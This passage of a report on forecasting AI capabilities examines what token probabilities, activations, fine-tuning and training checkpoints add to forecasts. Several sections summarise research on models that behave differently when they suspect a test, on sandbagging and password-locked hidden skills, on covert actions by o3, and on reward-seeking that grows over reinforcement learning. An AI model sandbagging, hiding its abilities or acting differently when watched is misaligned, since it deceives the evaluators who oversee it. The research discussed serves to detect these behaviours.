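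All of these forecasts concern an existing model facing more queries of the same kind, not the next model. A capability forecaster could measure the same quantities on several generations of models and extrapolate, but Jones and colleagues didn't try this. Each line is also fitted to only ten points, so the result depends heavily on which queries are in the sample.

Access to activations can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate how often a model gives a rare response. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used this access to build a modified version of a model that gives the rare response more often. They sampled from the modified version and weighted each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. For example, a response that the modified version gives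 100 times as often counts as one hundredth of a case.

This method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000. The experiments used five open-weight models, none of them a reasoning model. Testing each request only once can miss many harmful answers. In these experiments, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of harmful requests when asked once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked 10,000 times.

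The same arithmetic would apply to rare successes on a hard task. But the forecaster would need a modified model that succeeds more often, and making a model more capable is probably harder than making it less cautious. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used activations to estimate much rarer events, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each event was a single next token, and the models had at most four layers.

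Forecasters can do some of this without special access. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses only prompts and responses. It takes the prompts that produced the most extreme responses in a sample, searches near them for prompts that produce even more extreme responses, and repeats. If each round keeps the top tenth, four rounds reach a 1-in-10,000 event. The researchers applied the method to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and needed as few as 200 evaluations.

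For those two models, however, the behaviour was overlong answers, so the search could measure its progress by length. A coding task marked only pass or fail doesn't allow this unless the test awards partial credit. The probabilities also apply to artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real use.

### Less noise in test scores

Token probabilities can make ordinary test results more precise too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a model's average score into two parts:

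Var(average score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n

Here n is the number of questions and x is the model's chance of success on a question, so Var(x) measures how much the questions differ in difficulty. E[σ²] is the average noise from grading a single attempt. If the forecaster can read x directly from the token probabilities, the noise term disappears.

If a model's chances of success on 100 questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then Var(x), the variance in those chances across questions, is 1/12, and E[σ²], the average variance from sampling one answer per question, is 1/6. Reading the token probabilities removes the sampling variance, which is two thirds of the total. Tripling the number of questions would reduce the variance of the average score by the same amount. Repeated attempts at each question achieve much of the same gain.

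| Method, on 100 questions | Share of the original variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per question | 1 | 5.0 points |
| Two attempts | 2/3 | 4.1 points |
| Four attempts | 1/2 | 3.5 points |
| Six attempts | 4/9 | 3.3 points |
| Token probabilities | 1/3 | 2.9 points |

METR already runs each model six times per task, so in this example token probabilities would only reduce its standard error from 3.3 points to 2.9. The real gain would be smaller, because on many of METR's tasks a model either passes every run or fails every run, which leaves little noise to remove. Token probabilities also wouldn't fix the shortage of long tasks.

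Forecasters can also compare two models more precisely, without any extra access, by comparing their results question by question. If the models' chances of success vary equally across questions and have a correlation of 0.5, this method halves the variance that remains in the difference between their scores once the randomness in their answers is removed. Miller advises against trying to reduce noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, until the model always picks its most likely token. On a true-or-false test where the model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that turns every chance into 0 or 1 and triples the variance between questions.

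### Reasoning models and the loss of the one-pass reading

All the one-pass methods assume that the model answers at once. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, and its answer depends on what it wrote. The probability of answer *a* is then a sum over every possible chain *r*:

P(a) = Σ P(r) · P(a | r)

When a model reasons in a chain of thought before answering, token probabilities tell a forecaster little more than marking the answer would, because the chain has usually settled the answer by the time it ends. If a model reaches the correct answer in 30% of chains, the probability of that answer might be 0.99 after a good chain and 0.01 after a bad one, so the forecaster still has to sample many chains to estimate the 30%. Miller therefore recommends token probabilities only for tests without a chain of thought, and repeated attempts for the rest.

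Where the model allows it, a forecaster can switch the reasoning off and read the probability of an immediate answer. That measures a different ability from answering after reasoning. It may be worth tracking across models, but it could easily miss a jump like the one in late 2024, which came from reasoning.

Companies have also been withdrawing access to token probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for them unless reasoning effort is set to "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol don't accept that setting either. The API also doesn't show the text of the reasoning.

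Users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported that older OpenAI models, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, returned token probabilities with reasoning off, though requests for several alternatives per token often failed. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* why the newest models no longer returned probabilities when Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. The reply was that the omission was intended for all 3.x models.

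| Models | Token probabilities through the ordinary API |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | No, because users can't switch reasoning off |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | With reasoning off, and with some errors |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, according to a user |
| Gemini 3.x | No |
| Open-weight models | Yes, in full, for anyone who runs the model |

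Even where OpenAI still returns probabilities, it does so only for the text the model writes and a few alternatives at each position. Forecasters need further permission to score an answer they supply, as Jones and colleagues did. Companies have a reason to be careful with these probabilities, which can reveal a model's size and architecture, according to Charnock and colleagues.

### Models that recognise tests

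The main argument for access to activations concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and act accordingly. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), a policy blog post that the evaluation group Apollo Research wrote with the institute AVERI, argues that this awareness makes a model's outputs weak evidence. A model may behave well only because it suspects a test, and it may never mention the suspicion in its visible reasoning. The post concludes that evaluators need activations to detect this suspicion.

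There is good evidence that a model's awareness of being tested can change its behaviour. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing passages in which the model suspected a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is stronger evidence than a correlation. The experiment required permission to edit the chain of thought but no access to activations.

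The evidence for unspoken awareness of being tested comes from Anthropic's work on its own models. Anthropic studied Claude Mythos Preview with probes and a tool that describes activations in words, and found unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases. The model wrote down its suspicion in 0.8%. Anthropic also found signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time using Natural Language Autoencoders, another method for putting activations into words. These tools can misread a model, and a model can register that something looks like a test without acting on it. But when Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased, which suggests the signals affect behaviour.

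Apollo Research is concerned with loss of control and measures misbehaviour, but a capability forecaster also needs to know whether awareness changes scores. It could if models sandbag, or deliberately underperform, for example because they expect a high score to lead to restrictions. As with refusals, steady sandbagging would only make forecast dates too late, while sandbagging that grew from year to year would also flatten the trend. Apollo Research names sandbagging as a danger but doesn't estimate its effect on capability scores.

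Apollo Research proposes that a company able to suppress test awareness inside a model should give outside evaluators a version in which they can do the same. A forecaster could then measure how test awareness affects scores, without seeing any activations, by running the same tasks with suppression on and off. The company should also let evaluators apply a random change of the same strength to the activations for comparison, because changing a model's internals can lower its scores by itself.

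### Can activations improve a capability forecast?

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, by Tlaie and Farrell (2025), describes the access that different evaluation techniques require. With activations from individual layers, an evaluator can train probes, steer the model, or use sparse autoencoders, which break activations into more interpretable features. Researchers have already applied sparse autoencoders to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Tlaie and Farrell argue that such methods could reveal harmful capabilities that don't appear in a particular setting.

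The argument is plausible but untested for forecasting. Neither Tlaie and Farrell nor Apollo Research reports a case in which activations predicted what a later model could do. A model that represents a subject internally may also still be unable to finish a task in that subject.

Trends in activations are also hard to track across successive models. Each model arranges its activations differently, so researchers usually have to train a new probe for each one, whereas they can reuse the same test questions. If the probe results change from one model to the next, researchers have to work out whether the model or the probe caused the change.

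Researchers could directly test whether activations improve forecasts by using activations from earlier models to predict later models' scores, then comparing the errors with those of forecasts based on scores and token probabilities alone. They could do this with open-weight model families without any company's permission.

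## What does fine-tuning access add?

With fine-tuning access, a forecaster can change a model and measure the result. The forecaster can find out what an existing model could do after extra training that takes little compute, which its users or the company may soon carry out. A forecaster can also fine-tune small models and use the results to predict what a larger model will do without fine-tuning.

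### Predicting a larger model by training smaller ones

Some skills seem to appear suddenly as models improve. Every model above a certain pretraining loss scores no better than chance, and below that loss the scores start to climb. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning on examples of the task makes the climb start in weaker models, and that more examples move the starting point further. They described the relationship between score and loss as

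score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the pretraining loss, B is roughly the chance score, A is the steepness of the climb, and E is the loss at which the skill appears. They then assumed that E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

They fitted both formulas together to the results of many fine-tuning runs. To predict when the skill appears without fine-tuning, they set D to the small number of worked examples in an ordinary prompt.

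Suppose α is 1, and the skill appears at a loss of 2.10 after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples and at 1.98 after fine-tuning on 600. Each tenfold cut in examples then lowers the loss threshold by 0.12, so with six examples it would be 1.74. The forecaster still has to work out how much compute a model needs to reach that loss, and when a company will use that much.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a series of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the curve to checkpoints of the smallest model, which scored at or near chance, and checked it against the larger two. On all four tests, the predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early the prediction still worked.

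| Test | How far ahead the method worked, in training compute | Notice if compute grew fourfold a year (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 4.3 times | 13 months |
| GSM8K, school maths problems | 3.9 times | 12 months |
| CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times | 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday reasoning | 1.9 times | 6 months |

Predictions from earlier checkpoints fell outside the 0.1 margin, some by a lot. On GSM8K, one prediction failed even though an earlier one had succeeded. For comparison, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's coding results from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, but those models already had some coding skill.

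On APPS, a set of hard programming problems, the best of Meta's three LLaMA 2 models solved 0.16%. Snell and colleagues predicted that the skill would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. This is the method's boldest forecast, but it can't be checked because the largest LLaMA 2 model has only 70 billion parameters.

This example also shows how imprecise a margin of 0.1 can be. The predicted threshold was only about 0.15 below the 70-billion-parameter model's loss, but reaching it would take 4.6 times as many parameters. At that scale, an error of 0.1 in loss corresponds to nearly a threefold difference in model size. The same error matters less for small models, whose loss falls faster as they grow, but forecasters mostly want to know about large ones.

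A public fine-tuning service isn't enough to repeat this work on a closed model. The forecaster needs several checkpoints or related models, the pretraining loss of each, and permission to fine-tune them all many times. Snell and colleagues also warn that the method may not transfer to models trained in other ways, or to agents that must combine many skills. This is a serious limitation because companies now do so much reinforcement learning after pretraining that two models with the same pretraining loss can end up with very different abilities.

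### Newer tests and a method that uses hints

*Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning* applied the method to SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real problems in software projects. It fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B and reports that the results accurately predicted higher capabilities. This is encouraging because SWE-bench is much closer to agent work than the four original tests, but both models are small.

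Fine-tuning small models can mislead forecasters about larger ones. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5 on reasoning examples from DeepSeek R1. As few as 29 examples brought out substantial reasoning ability in the 32-billion-parameter version, while the 1.5- and 7-billion versions gained little or got worse. A forecaster with access to only the two smaller models would have seen little or no improvement to extrapolate from.

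Chance also affects when a skill appears. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten training runs at each model size, identical except for their random starting point. The same skill appeared at different times in different runs, and in some small models it never appeared. Even a perfect forecasting method would therefore have to predict a range.

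Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get a similar kind of forecast without fine-tuning. They make the test easier by degrees, for example by showing the model the first 30% of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some of its words hidden. Small models that score near zero on the original test do better with hints, and their scores rise smoothly with both model size and the amount of help. Apart from adjustments for the lowest and highest possible scores, the fitted curve is

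score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)))

where C is the logarithm of the model's compute or size and H is the amount of help. Setting H to zero gives the prediction for the original test.

The method's median error across several model families and three tests was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a curve fitted to ordinary scores. It also predicted, to within 3 points, the 25.9% GSM8K score of a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit. That forecast needed access to logits, because the hints came from mixing the model's logits with those of a stronger model. It also needed several training runs of the same size. With one run at each size, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

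The versions that only change the prompt need less access, but each was far off when used alone to predict more than tenfold ahead in compute. Their errors were in opposite directions, so averaging their predictions worked well. The 1,000-fold result isn't directly comparable with the 3.9-fold result for fine-tuning on GSM8K, because the studies used different models and one predicted a score while the other predicted a threshold. Still, a forecaster who can query a family of models but not fine-tune them should probably try hints first. Hints mainly require a set of worked solutions, which will be harder to write as models become more capable than the people writing them.

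### Recovering hidden skills

Fine-tuning can also reveal skills that a model has but doesn't show. To test how well this works, researchers need models whose hidden skills they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made such models by training them to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the skills without the password.

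On tasks with long answers, such as programming and maths, fine-tuning on one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer is a single letter and so carries little information. Small models that were locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked later.

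Other work suggests that bringing out an existing skill takes little training. *Bits That Count* found that a few bits of information in a single example can bring out much of a model's maximum performance if the model already has the skill. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the gain from fine-tuning. A forecaster could record how many examples each new generation of models needs to show a skill. If the number falls from thousands to a handful, the next generation may well show the skill without fine-tuning.

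Fine-tuning on poor demonstrations gives poor results, however many are used. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on answers from the weaker Llama 7B, the models did better than Llama 7B but often fell far short of their hidden ability. This will be a problem when models know more than the people writing the demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning avoids the problem if the forecaster can recognise a good answer, because it rewards the model's own successes. It recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in criticising code, but did much worse in maths when the locked model almost never got a problem right. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a round of 640 attempts has a 6% chance of including a success to reward. If it succeeds once in 100 attempts, the same round would include about six successes.

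Prompting worked as well as fine-tuning in some cases, mostly easy ones. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team train models, some of which hid their skills, and a second team try to identify the ones that did. Prompting and reading transcripts mostly worked in a practice round with simple models. In the final round, where one model had learned to imitate a weaker model's token probabilities, the second team classified only one of five models correctly without training the models further.

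Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of a task fully restored the hidden skill on that task. It also improved some honest models, so the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. A forecaster who wants each model's best score doesn't need this classification, because the score is useful whether the model was hiding the skill or just needed an example.

According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), fine-tuning also recovered hidden skills in an earlier study, *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025), but adding a fixed change to the activations did not. The 2026 paper's method, which changes the activations in a more targeted way, matched fine-tuning on 11 locked models. A forecaster with access to activations might therefore not need to fine-tune.

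Researchers deliberately hid the skills of these locked models, and Greenblatt et al. and Taylor et al. both warn that naturally hidden skills may be harder to recover.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, its researchers trained the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to find out how capable users could make it (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, and mainly used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods.

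The biology scores rose substantially, mostly because the model stopped refusing and got better at using a web browser. On one set of long-answer questions, the released model scored zero because it refused them all, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

Training helped little with hacking. Scores on professional-level competition problems rose slightly, possibly from noise. In simulated networks, no model completed any task without hints. The biology gains had come from removing refusals and adding browsing, but the original model had never refused the hacking tests, and browsing rarely helped with them. Fine-tuning on successful solutions from another model didn't help either. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to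 solve 75% of the professional-level problems at least once.

Most of the remaining failures came from the model's general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time, misusing tools and giving up too soon. A forecaster could reasonably conclude that the next model's hacking ability would depend more on general progress with agents than on specialised training. Even after training, the model performed worse overall than OpenAI's o3. It generally beat other open models in biology, but they hadn't received the same training, so the comparison understates what those models could do.

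METR (2025) reviewed the method, working from a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts of a different model that OpenAI had trained in a similar way. It made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, while METR's table lists eight as implemented. METR recommended that OpenAI show which failures came from refusals and which from lack of ability. Forecasters need to know the difference because a little training can remove refusals, while a lack of ability may last until the next model. OpenAI responded by publishing results for a version trained only to stop refusing.

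METR considered five of its six most urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth partly addressed. In the sixth, METR had asked for clear criteria for "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI considers a model able to significantly increase the risk of severe harm. OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't share them. Outsiders could see how much the scores had changed but not how close they were to the thresholds. The review was also narrow because OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days.

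### Which access answers which question?

| Access | Forecasting question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning through an API | Does the model have a skill that a few examples can bring out? | Needs good demonstrations |
| Reinforcement learning | How good could the model become with serious further training? | Needs some early successes and reliable grading |
| Custom loss functions | How much must the model change before the skill appears? | Little evidence that they improve forecasts |
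| Helpful-only model | How much of a low score comes from refusals? | May still hide skills in other ways |
| Fine-tuning on a series of checkpoints | When will larger models show the skill without extra training? | Has worked only about fourfold ahead in compute |

A model's score after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers, can be a poor predictor of its score after reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that repeating the same examples more often could raise a model's score after fine-tuning but lower its score after subsequent reinforcement learning. With Qwen3 models, fine-tuning on more examples greatly improved the score before reinforcement learning but did not change the score after it. A forecaster with access only to supervised fine-tuning could easily pick the wrong model as the most promising.

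Forecasters can get some idea of the effect of reinforcement learning without doing any, by giving a model several attempts at each problem. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that models generally did better after reinforcement learning if they had solved more problems at least once in several attempts beforehand. This method doesn't work well for agent tasks, because base models usually can't operate the tools and score near zero however often they try.

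In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) replayed successful work by stronger agents up to the edit that fixed the software, then asked the base model to take over. They gave ten base models 16 attempts at each such step. The resulting ranking closely matched that of the finished models on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of SWE-bench, with a rank correlation of 0.988. For HumanEval, a standard test of short programs, the correlation was −0.394. The method needs access to base models, and it predicts how the finished models will rank but not what they will score.

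With a custom loss function, the forecaster could, for example, minimise

loss = error on the examples + λ × change from the original model

where the change is measured between the old and new token probabilities. A larger λ allows the model to change less. If a skill still appears when λ is large, the original model was probably close to showing it. This is a sensible experiment, but counting how many examples the model needs may answer much the same question with an ordinary fine-tuning service.

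The value of a helpful-only model depends on the subject being tested. In the gpt-oss study, the score on one biology test was zero entirely because of refusals. But o3 refused only 0.7% of the hacking tests, so Wallace and colleagues used its ordinary version for those. If a model refuses 30% of tasks and passes 49% of the full set, it passes 70% of the tasks it attempts. Its pass rate on the refused tasks could be lower, because they may be harder, and forecasters can only find out by testing a helpful-only version.

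The forecaster should also compare the two versions on harmless tasks, because training a model not to refuse can affect its abilities. Wallace and colleagues cut refusals to nearly zero while maintaining scores on tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. When Taylor and colleagues trained models not to refuse, scores on most tasks fell and the training did not reveal the models' hidden skills. Companies would also need to make helpful-only versions in much the same way each time, or forecasters could mistake a change in method for progress.

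### How a restricted service can understate ability

A company may filter out training examples on dangerous subjects because of the risk of misuse. The forecaster then has to train the model on other subjects and hope that the effect carries over to the dangerous ones.

Experiments by Taylor and colleagues show how this can fail. One model, Cedar, hid its abilities on many kinds of task, and training it on a single science example raised its score on a set of hacking problems by 17 percentage points. Another, Oak, hid its ability only on the hacking problems. Training Oak on a reasoning example raised its score on similar reasoning questions by 7 points but didn't improve its hacking. A forecaster whose fine-tuning service rejected hacking examples would have discovered much of Cedar's hidden ability but none of Oak's.

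Greenblatt and colleagues got more encouraging results when they trained on one branch of maths, which unlocked the others even when each had its own password. Training on a subject outside the locked set did little. None of these experiments used a company's actual filter, so the size of the effect on real services is unknown.

Other restrictions can have the same effect. If a service doesn't offer reinforcement learning, the forecaster can't build on a model's own successes. Supervised fine-tuning can make a reasoning model worse, because demonstrations from another model may disrupt its reasoning. A low limit on the number of training examples would matter most for tasks like MMLU.

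A score from a restricted fine-tuning service is a lower bound on what the model can do, because the restrictions may be why a fine-tuned model fails a task. Forecasters can estimate how much the restrictions lower scores by fine-tuning an open-weight model with and without them. The company could also run the examples its service rejected on its own computers and return only the scores.

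## What do checkpoints and training-loss curves add?

A forecaster who can only test a finished model gets one set of scores. The company that trained it has many more measurements, including the loss throughout training, scores for saved checkpoints, and results from smaller models trained the same way to plan the large one. With these, a forecaster can fit a curve to a consistent series and extend it to models that don't exist yet.

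### Fitting a scaling law

The usual scaling law for loss and compute is

L = E + A·C^(−α)

where L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A and α set how large the rest of the loss is and how quickly it shrinks.

Suppose a company trains three small models with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and gets losses of 1.50, 1.20 and 0.99. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.30 and the second by 0.21, which is 70% as much. Under the formula, each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by 70% as much as the one before. These reductions add up to 0.30 / (1 − 0.7) = 1.00, so the loss can't fall below 0.50. That gives E = 0.50, A = 1.00 and α = 0.155.

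| Compute | Loss | Loss if the third measurement were 1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 (measured) | 1.50 (measured) |
| 10 | 1.20 (measured) | 1.20 (measured) |
| 100 | 0.99 (measured) | 1.00 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.84 (predicted) | 0.87 (predicted) |
| 10,000 | 0.74 (predicted) | 0.78 (predicted) |

The last column shows how much a small error matters. If the third loss were 1.00, the same calculation would put E at 0.60, and reaching a loss of 0.74 would take almost four times as much compute. If compute grew fourfold a year, the forecast date would be about a year later. Companies therefore fit these laws to more than three models, which outsiders usually can't do.

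### Turning one score into a trajectory

Checkpoints and smaller sister models give a forecaster different parts of the curve. A more detailed scaling law, from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022), separates the effects of model size and training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The checkpoints from one training run show what happens as the number of training tokens grows and the number of parameters stays the same. Sister models of different sizes show the effect of the number of parameters.

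Suppose E is 0.50 and a model's size term, A/N^α, is 0.20. The model's loss will level off near 0.70 however long the company trains it. A forecaster who has only this model's checkpoints can estimate the 0.70 but can't tell how much of it comes from the model's size, and could easily conclude that pretraining has little left to gain when a larger model would do much better. A forecaster who also had checkpoints from two or three sister models would avoid this mistake.

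A checkpoint from halfway through a training run usually looks worse than a model whose training the company had planned to end at that point. This is because companies usually reduce the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, towards the end of a run, and this brings an extra drop in loss. To correct for this, the forecaster needs to know the learning-rate schedule.

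Researchers can practise on open models. *Pythia* (Biderman and colleagues, 2023) released 16 models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with 154 checkpoints each. The models were trained on their data in the same order, so a researcher can compare a small and a large model after both have been trained on exactly the same text.

Small sister models can mislead a forecaster if a new training method works better at scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in small runs and 4 times as efficient in runs with 100,000 times as much compute. A forecaster who measured the gain only on small models would expect almost no improvement in large runs. The sister models need to cover a wide enough range of sizes to show whether the gain grows with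 scale.

### From loss to test scores

The best-known demonstration of a scaling law is in OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report*. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It used the formula in the first example above and measured loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data.

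OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success rate on some of the HumanEval programming problems, but it warned that other abilities were harder to forecast. On a task called hindsight neglect, which asks whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A forecaster who knew GPT-4's exact loss could still have wrongly predicted that its score would fall.

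Open model families allow a more systematic test. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia and colleagues trained a "ladder" of small models and used them to predict the test scores of two larger ones, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They first used model size and the amount of training data to predict the task loss, the model's error on the correct answers to a test's questions. They then used an S-curve to convert the task loss into a score.

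Training the whole ladder took about 1% of the compute used to train the two target models. On four multiple-choice tests, the predictions for both models were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores. On four others, the average error was 6.9 points, often because scores on those tests varied a lot between checkpoints of the same model. A forecaster with checkpoints can measure that variation in advance and give more weight to the steadier tests.

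*DataDecide* (Magnusson and colleagues, 2025) studied the easier problem of predicting which of two training datasets would produce the better large model, using 25 datasets. The ranking of models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted about 80% of the comparisons between models with 1 billion, and none of eight methods that fitted scaling laws predicted more accurately for the same compute. A method like this can work well for a company that only has to choose a dataset, but a forecaster who wants to know how good the next model will be needs an estimate of its actual performance as well as a ranking.

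In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-analysed existing results and found that test scores closely followed a simple scaling law in only 39% of cases. In the rest, scores moved irregularly, got worse with scale or didn't improve. Apparently harmless changes to the setup, such as measuring loss on different text, could change the trend completely.

The ladder results are therefore close to a best case, because they come from one team using one training recipe and tests that suited the method. To check which tests have predictable scores, a forecaster could leave out the largest model in a company's ladder and try to predict its scores from the smaller ones, which a loss curve alone would not allow.

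### Reinforcement learning has its own curves

Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted curves to that stage separately. They used more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics processors and found that the success rate followed an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start of a run, and A is the success rate at which the run would eventually stop improving. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the success rate rises. Different training methods had different values of A, so a method that looked better early in a run could end up worse. With a stable method, Khatri and colleagues could extend the curve from the early part of a run to predict the result after 100,000 processor-hours.

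For a closed model, a forecaster would need the company's reward curve or a series of checkpoints to make this prediction. It would also cover only problems similar to those in training. The forecaster could test whether the gain carries over to other work by running the checkpoints on a separate set of tasks, such as METR's.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used checkpoints in this way to study a change in behaviour. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often.

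The versions of o3 came from the same run, so the amount of reinforcement learning is the obvious explanation. A comparison with a separate model would have been less clear, because the two would also have differed in size, data and pretraining. The study measured what the model tended to do rather than what it could do, but the same checkpoints would let a forecaster see whether an ability was still growing when the company stopped training. If it had levelled off, the forecaster would have less reason to expect a jump from a longer run.

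### How the companies' loss curves became public

Outsiders had almost no figures for the pretraining loss of leading closed models until November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published a series going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that companies should compare their progress on pretraining loss and use it in shared safety standards. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood.

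The series covers 13 models and measures their loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity, on a fixed set of internal company code. Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the most recent models. Pachocki put a model OpenAI had used for mathematics at around 0.76. The post also extended the trend to between 0.68 and 0.70, without a definite prediction of which abilities would appear there.

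Two days later METR published an analysis of the figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to them and found a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. The analysis left out an unreleased OpenAI model shown on the same chart. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times.

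After OpenAI's release, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, November 30, 2026) called on Anthropic, Google and others to publish their own figures, even if nobody could compare the numbers between companies at first. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer released the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

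Each company measured loss on its own code, so a forecaster can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster in 2026, though the change was less clear than in OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR's partial explanation is that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat.

### Did pretraining really speed up in 2026?

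The answer makes a large difference to forecasts. A forecaster starting from 0.76 in November 2026 might ask when OpenAI will reach 0.69, the middle of Pachocki's extrapolated range.

| What happens next | Fall in loss per year | Date for 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| The 2026 rate continues | 0.156 | Spring 2027 |
| The loss returns to its average rate since GPT-4 | 0.041 | Summer 2028 |
| The loss returns to METR's rate for 2022 to 2025 | 0.022 | Early 2030 |

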